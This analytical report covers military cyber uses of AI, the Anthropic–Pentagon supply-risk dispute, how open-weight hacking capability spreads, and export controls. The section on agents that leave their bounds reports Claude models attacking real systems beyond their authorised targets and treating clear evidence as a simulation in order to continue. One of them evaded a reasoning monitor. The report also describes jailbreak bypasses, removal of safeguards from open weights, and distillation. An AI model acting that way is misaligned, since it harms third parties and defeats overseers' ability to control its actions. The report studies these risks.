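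The firmest evidence about Cyber Command comes from its budget requests. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. According to the budget documents, the money is for processing large volumes of data, identifying malicious activity and responding to threats faster than people can. These uses fit defence and analysis better than attack, but an unclassified budget is unlikely to detail offensive work. Congress may also cut the requested amounts.

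Novotny was responsible for AI in both offence and defence until September, when he was replaced by Ronzelle Green, previously head of research at the agency that analyses satellite imagery. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command was testing different degrees of human oversight and "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". This is a commitment about deployment by one official who has since left the post. It would allow anything from an operator approving each command to one approving a mission and watching the agent carry it out. He also said that the military's purpose was, to some extent, "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". A civilian developer would be unlikely to say that about its own product, and this difference in aims helps explain why standard safeguards suit a cyber command so badly.

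### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main public dispute over military limits began with two contract clauses. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) describes the Pentagon's position as use for any legal purpose, with no restrictions from Anthropic.

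Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

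The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic, finding it "undisputed" that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Whitford, *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

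The victory left in force Anthropic's other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, announced in September that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers.

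On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

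Throughout this period, part of the same department was using Anthropic's most capable model. DW reports that Michael explained the apparent contradiction by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment". A less flattering explanation is that the government treated Anthropic as a partner only where it had no other supplier, and otherwise as a risk.

### Who should decide

One argument for leaving the limits to government is accountability, since voters can replace a government but can't change a software company's terms. Another is that states have duties in war that they can't hand to a supplier. Khlaaf criticized the companies on this ground, telling The Intercept it is "a worrying development" that private corporations can make decisions in warfare that are ultimately state obligations. Her objection covers the guardrails that constrain a state's military use, so it applies to companies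 that impose strict limits as well as to those that remove them.

A commander can't plan around a tool that the supplier might restrict halfway through an operation. Some defence officials told Axios that Anthropic's stance proved the military couldn't rely on it when needed, which the company denies. The worry is reasonable for any hosted model, but the events of 2026 give it little support. The Pentagon itself ordered Claude out of its systems in March, and the White House caused parts of the NSA to abruptly lose Mythos 5 in June. There is no publicly known case of Anthropic cutting off a military user in the middle of a mission.

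Defenders of a supplier's right to refuse can accept that elected governments decide what the armed forces may do, but they argue that this authority doesn't oblige a private company to build whatever those forces want. A developer also knows things about its model that a customer may not. OpenAI's tests, for example, showed that GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes attacked machines outside its assigned targets. Refusing to let such an agent operate unsupervised is ordinary engineering caution, even when the customer's orders are legal, because the agent may still be unfit to carry them out.

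This reasoning strongly supports limits based on reliability, because the developer has the evidence. It gives less support to limits based on a company's views about which foreign governments should be hacked, because its engineers have no special knowledge of that question. Anthropic's two limits fall between these cases. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons can rest largely on reliability, but its objection to mass surveillance is about civil liberties, which a model might harm by doing the work well. A company may still decline such work on moral grounds, as people and firms do in other trades, provided the government remains free to buy elsewhere.

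The Pentagon went beyond buying from other suppliers by designating Anthropic a supply risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands. This is the strongest part of its case. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract, but a designation also pushes other contractors to drop the supplier. OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, told the government that it opposed the designation. The counterargument is that a department can't safely depend on software whose maker might object to how it is used, even inside a contractor's systems. That would justify removing Claude from sensitive work, but the argument is less persuasive because the NSA had been installing a stronger model from the same company.

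The agreements suggest that the principle was more flexible than either side claimed. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's written limits, then accepted a deal in which OpenAI, by its own account, controls the filters and can change them. The government also accepted a supplier's limits when it needed the product badly enough. The NSA contract reportedly banned processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording that had wrecked the earlier talks. The White House wanted to use that contract as a template for other companies.

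Public rules made by a legislature could address both of Khlaaf's criticisms, which none of these contracts does. If minimal refusals mean minimal safeguards, the state is asking for too little restraint. Companies are also the wrong party to decide on the restraints, if they are the ones writing them. The rules could require certain refusals in every military model, and independent tests that those refusals work, whoever supplies the software. They would also cover models that have no supplier to object. If Cyber Command adapts an open-weight model, no company can refuse, and the only limits are those the government sets for itself.

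## How unfiltered models and tools spread

Filters, vetting and contracts depend on a dangerous capability staying with the people the developer or the government chose, but it may spread beyond them. Another company may publish a comparable model for anyone to download. A thief may copy a restricted model, or a competitor may train a new one to imitate it. A state may lose attack tools it built, and a worm or an AI agent may reach systems its operator never meant it to touch. Better filters on civilian products help with only some of these problems.

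### Safeguards in downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The weights do include the refusals the model learned in training, but these are a fairly light adjustment to a model that already has the cyber skills. A little further training can undo them and leave most of the model's other abilities intact. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases a model's weights also permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

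Altered models are easy to find. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 online repositories of models with modified safeguards. In a sample of 20, the altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. The repository count includes some repackaged copies of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people use the models or how many use them for hacking.

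The strongest recent open-weight models hardly need altering before they will help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refused none of the 13 simulated attacks in a test by Irregular and completed three of them at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. AISI, which has no such competing interest, also found that safeguards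 barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a planned two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time for defenders, and any refusals Z.ai added would be as easy to remove as the rest.

Publishing weights still has important benefits. AISI notes that users can host the model privately, adapt it to particular tasks, and keep a version that no provider can change or retire. Hugging Face relied on private hosting when it investigated the July intrusion into its systems.

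### How far behind open-weight models run

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines many tests into one score. In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, about the same as the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

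In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
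| AISI, July, tests of single skills | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

The estimates are closer than they look because Lee and Barry count back from October, whereas AISI counts from one model's release to another's. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, between four and six months after the two closed models ranked directly above and below it.

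The gap also depends on the task. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Even the result for finding flaws may overstate its ability. In a separate test by Irregular, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Pogorelec. Good scores on famous open-source programs may therefore not carry over to a company's private software, though closed models also draw on memorized code.

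Kimi K3.1 Pro's result is more worrying than the length of the gap. In June, the White House was restricting who could use Mythos 5, and by November anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that each successful attack cost about $42. But neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The result also doesn't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write the full exploits that Kimi K3 failed to write in July, because that was a different test.

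In the spring, Anthropic forecast that tools comparable to Mythos Preview could be widely available within six to 24 months. That forecast now looks slow, because Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29, less than six months after the company announced Mythos Preview, that such models had arrived.

### What the lag buys

A filter on the newest closed model therefore keeps a particular skill from most attackers for perhaps four to seven months. The filter is still useful after that, because by then the closed model usually has newer skills to withhold. But it only delays attackers' access to each skill, and the delay doesn't help unless defenders patch their systems.

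Suppose that defenders with early access find a flaw on the first day and need a month to write a patch. After that, half of the machines still vulnerable install it every *h* months. If open-weight models catch up after *L* months, the share of machines still exposed is

2^(−(*L* − 1)/*h*)

The table gives the results for three invented patching speeds and the two ends of AISI's July estimate.

| Time for half the remaining machines to install the patch | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
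|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

A longer lag would do little for equipment patched at the slowest speed. Three extra months would reduce the exposed share from 84% to 71%, while patching at the three-month speed would reduce it to 50% without a longer lag. Governments and developers that want more from restricted access should therefore put much of their effort into getting patches installed. The calculation favors defenders because it assumes that they find the same flaws that attackers will later look for.

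A patch can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. In an offline test, the model reverse-engineered the fixes without human help and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A user who visited a web page containing one of these exploits could have lost files from their computer, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model might. Restricting Mythos does not address this problem, so software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

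Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the dangers of open models after many critical flaws became public in October. Lambert's best guess was that the effort to patch the internet had sped up, and that the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". This is a reasonable interpretation of a rise in disclosures.

At least seven Chinese developers now release strong models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of China's AI. Restricting one more company would therefore make little difference. This makes the argument of *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) much stronger in December than it was in June, when Uren concluded that there was no longer much point in arguing about who should have Mythos. That conclusion was premature, because GLM-5.2, the best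 open-weight model for hacking at the time, completed no full exploits in the joint British and American test, and Glasswing's members found many thousands of flaws over the following months.

### Theft and imitation

The public product, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, have the same weights, so someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. Vetting Mythos customers carefully would not help if Fable's weights were easier to steal.

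Earlier leaks came from people who were allowed to have the weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither model was a dangerous hacking tool, but the leaks suggest that every organisation with its own copy adds to the risk of a leak. Installing a model on a military network adds to this risk too. The network may be much harder for a criminal to enter than a company's, but the developer can no longer see who copies the weights.

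Developers can make theft harder by limiting the number of staff who can reach the weights, encrypting them and capping the data that leaves the servers. A cap works because the weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. Users would hardly notice the cap, because text answers are tiny. However, an insider could get around it by copying the weights onto a physical drive. In 2024, the research institute RAND set out five levels of weight security. The highest should withstand the most capable states, and RAND thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

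A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of them could have looked like ordinary customer accounts.

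Filters give some protection against distillation, because a model that never answers with an exploit provides no exploits to copy. But Anthropic said the campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which it has to offer to civilian customers. It also says Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from those general abilities. A competitor could copy them through permitted requests and then train its model further by having it practise hacking. According to Axios, Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This doesn't show that Z.ai copied anyone, but it does mean that other developers can produce some of the skill themselves, so stopping distillation entirely would slow them without keeping the skill from them.

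### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known case of a state losing control of a cyber weapon is EternalBlue, an exploit that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to run an attacker's code on a machine without a password. The NSA reportedly developed it and used it for more than five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other stolen tools, and the public still doesn't know how the group got them. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

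WannaCry appeared on May 12. It combined EternalBlue with ransomware and spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher then registered a web address the worm was checking, which stopped most copies from spreading further. The worm disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

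NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers got it into companies through an update to Ukrainian tax software. Once inside a network, it spread with EternalBlue and with passwords it found on infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. Maersk, the shipping company, lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost considerably more. The NSA's leak accounts for only part of NotPetya's total damage of more than $10 billion, because NotPetya would have done some of that damage with stolen passwords alone.

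The precedent is relevant to military AI because a secret, well-funded agency with every reason to protect its tools still lost them. The agency could not recall the leaked tool, and the victims were mostly hospitals and companies that had no part in any conflict.

A leaked model would be worse in other ways. EternalBlue attacked one flaw, and Microsoft's patch closed it on every machine that installed it. A model can look for new flaws, and no single company can patch them all. The NSA was able to warn Microsoft before the leak, but nobody would know which software makers to warn about flaws that a stolen model hadn't found yet.

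A model is harder to steal and use than an exploit. An exploit is small enough to email, while the strongest models are enormous and need expensive hardware. Using an exploit also exposes it to the victim. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, perhaps after observing them in an attack. An agency that attacks with a model running on its own servers doesn't expose the model's weights in this way.

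It does expose whatever exploits the model writes. For now, this may be the closer parallel to 2017. An agency with a strong model can build up many more exploits than its human staff could write, and each one it keeps secret leaves everyone else's software unpatched. If the collection leaked, the thieves could use the exploits without the model.

### Worms and agents that leave their bounds

A tool can also spread without anyone leaking it, and careful design can limit a worm's effects more reliably than its spread. Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, had reached around 100,000 computers by 2010. It did little harm to most of them because its destructive part ran only when it found particular industrial equipment. NotPetya, which had no comparable limit, was apparently aimed at Ukraine but also hit Rosneft, the Russian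 state oil company.

AI agents pose a different problem because they choose their next step as they work. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products, as is normal in such tests.

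The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. The model first looked for a way to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, used it to register with PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

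Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic re-ran parts of the task with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but later decided that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

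Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It had identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real, but it kept going in most re-runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abandon its task.

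In each of these cases, the model was trying to finish its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, so the cases don't show that escape was a goal. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it was given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A military order would normally name its targets, which should make such attacks less likely.

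Even so, the incidents are a serious warning about military variants, because a military agent may work under the same conditions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but an offensive unit would give it that instruction. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, but a military customer might ask for a model without those classifiers. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

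Clear network boundaries are not enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An agent that attacks foreign networks also needs internet access.

Newer models do better, but still not well enough to run unsupervised. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Open-weight models may be no safer. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing code from memory. This is much less serious than breaking into a company, but an armed force that adapts such a model would have to find and correct the behaviour itself.

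### Should military systems use separate models?

If capabilities spread so easily, a state might try to keep its military AI entirely separate from commercial models. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker suggested in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that this may be necessary. They focused mainly on intelligence and choosing military targets, and worried that commercial models bring personal data and new weaknesses into military systems.

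The argument about weaknesses applies strongly to hacking. If a military agent has the same weights as a public product, an enemy can buy a subscription and practise prompt injection on the public model. It can then plant the successful prompts in its own networks for the military agent to read. The enemy couldn't practise this way against a separately trained model. Keeping the two models separate would also keep records of secret operations out of any model that the public can query.

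A separate military model would do little to keep offensive skill out of civilian hands. Mythos Preview acquired that skill in a commercial laboratory, and open-weight models are acquiring it without the Pentagon's help. A military model would also be another file worth stealing, perhaps the most dangerous one, because it would rarely refuse requests and would be trained on real operations. NSA hacking tools leaked in 2017, and a military model might leak too.

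An insulated model would be expensive. The state would have to train it from scratch or pay a company to do so, then repeat the work every few months to keep up. In May, the NSA's only quick way to get a strong model onto its classified networks was reportedly a commercial product. An insulated model would also lose the scrutiny of thousands of outside users and testers. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records and later scanned 481 million. A military programme might have far fewer records, and nobody outside it would see them.

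In a cheaper, one-way arrangement, the armed force would start from a commercial or open-weight model, train a separate copy on its own networks, and never return the weights or the data to the developer. This would protect its operational secrets at a modest cost, but an enemy could still study the original model. That risk is probably acceptable for an agent that scans the military's own systems. It is much harder to accept for an agent that attacks foreign networks without a person approving each step, because an enemy who learns to mislead the public model might be able to choose the agent's next target.

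## What export rules and the law of war cover

A government that wants to keep an AI model away from foreign armies can use export law, which limits what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. Other laws govern how companies sell AI to civilians and how armed forces fight. In June 2026, the US government applied export law to a model the public was already using, which tested how far that law could reach.

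### The June order

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it on June 9. They found prompts that made it identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call on another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's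 Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

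On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

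Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. It had also promised to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on the release of current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

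### Whether the bypass justified it

Lutnick's letter cited a military reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried China might copy the model through distillation. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none exceeded the standard Mythos had set.

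The government had begun to distrust Anthropic before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being the whole reason for it.

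The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

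Anthropic's technical case is strong. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also spotted the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could also write the report's one exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese military intelligence had little need for Fable 5 to do this work. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

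These results show that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. They don't rule out a worse bypass, and the partial jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed in about two days would have been better evidence for the government. It would have been reasonable for officials to fear what a foreign intelligence service could do with more time, but that fear applies to any hosted model. An order aimed at one company needed evidence about what that company's model added.

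The official explanation did not include that evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company doesn't say whether CAISI reached that view before or after the order.

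### Nationality is a poor filter

US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule works reasonably well for a factory or laboratory, where an employer knows its staff and can restrict who sees a drawing. But Fable 5 was a consumer product, and Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

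Checking passports when users sign up would not have covered indirect use. A company may build Fable into a sales system or a coding tool, and an employee in another country may then send it requests without knowing which model they are using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such use can also count as a deemed export, including use through an autonomous agent. To comply, the company would have to know the nationality of everyone whose requests reach the model.

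Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order shut out allied defenders and Anthropic's own engineers but did not target American criminals, and a foreign intelligence service could still have worked through an American's account. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries. The second letter corrected much of this by exempting vetted organisations and their foreign staff. It relied on the same kind of judgement as trusted access, which holds the organisation responsible for its people.

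The verification Anthropic introduced later would make a nationality rule easier to apply to a small group, such as a security team of 25 whose members could submit their passports. For a public model, the realistic choices are still to serve everyone outside a few blocked countries or to serve nobody.

### Using a model as an export

Commerce imposed the order through an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly often to firms exporting chips or chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Kessler said such letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments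 that a licence application involves, and this one had no interagency review.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two other things that were new. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights, and it treated use of the model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without receiving any code or controlled technology, has not received an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

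The letter's legal grounds did not fit its scope well. One provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for people from every country. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the company's immediate complaint.

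Even a legally doubtful order can influence other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June 2 executive order. That route is officially voluntary, but critics doubt this, and his remark is the best support for their view so far.

In November, Commerce issued a public rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule narrows the bureau's earlier position on remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It depends on where a company and its owners are based, which a data centre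 can check far more easily than each user's nationality.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which, according to GAO, the congressional audit office, had required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the government never enforced the older rule. As a result, American export regulations now deal more explicitly with renting chips to a Chinese company than with sending it the weights of a hacking model. The Commerce Department can still act by private letter, as it did in June. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical criteria under a temporary export category, so that every developer would know which models concern the department.

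### Older rules on intrusion software

Export officials struggled with dual-use hacking tools long before language models could write them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and Russia, on which weapons and dual-use goods should require an export license. In 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

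The controls cover products specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. A platform for producing and managing exploits may therefore be controlled even though an exploit is not.

Security researchers objected that "technology for developing" intrusion software could include a bug report sent to a foreign software company. The US government proposed a strict version of the controls in 2015 and withdrew it after protests. In 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, as well as tools limited to authorised software updates. The American version took effect in 2022, with an exception that lets people share most ordinary security work across most borders without a licence.

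The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar list binding on member states. It also lets authorities require a licence to export unlisted surveillance tools when a buyer may use them for repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Because this power concerns covert surveillance of people, it would apply much more clearly to an AI agent that reads dissidents' messages than to one that floods a server.

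Export control lists rely heavily on the phrase "specially designed or modified", which is hard to apply to AI models. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. If so, the model was not specially designed for intrusion, although it writes exploits better than many products that were. OpenAI did train GPT-5.6-Cyber for such work, so the case for controlling it is stronger.

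A military variant may fall under another entry. In 2019, Wassenaar's members added software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations to their munitions list. A model that an armed force has trained on its own operations would probably qualify. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it has the same weights as a civilian product and differs in its filters. The table applies the lists to five cases that the texts don't mention directly.

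| What a foreign customer receives | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general coding model | Probably not listed | The developer didn't design it specially for intrusion |
| Weights of a model trained to write exploits | Possibly listed | The training may count as special design or modification |
| Weights of a variant trained for military attacks | Probably listed as a munition | The 2019 entry covers such software |
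| Weights that anyone can already download | Generally exempt | The controls largely exclude public software and technology |
| Answers from a model on the developer's server | Unsettled | The customer gets no software, but an answer may contain controlled technology |

Export controls exempt public software, so they don't cover publicly released models, which are the hardest to recall. The exemption makes sense because a licence can do little about a file that is already on thousands of computers. But it means that a developer may need permission to send a model to one foreign customer and not need it to release the same model to everyone.

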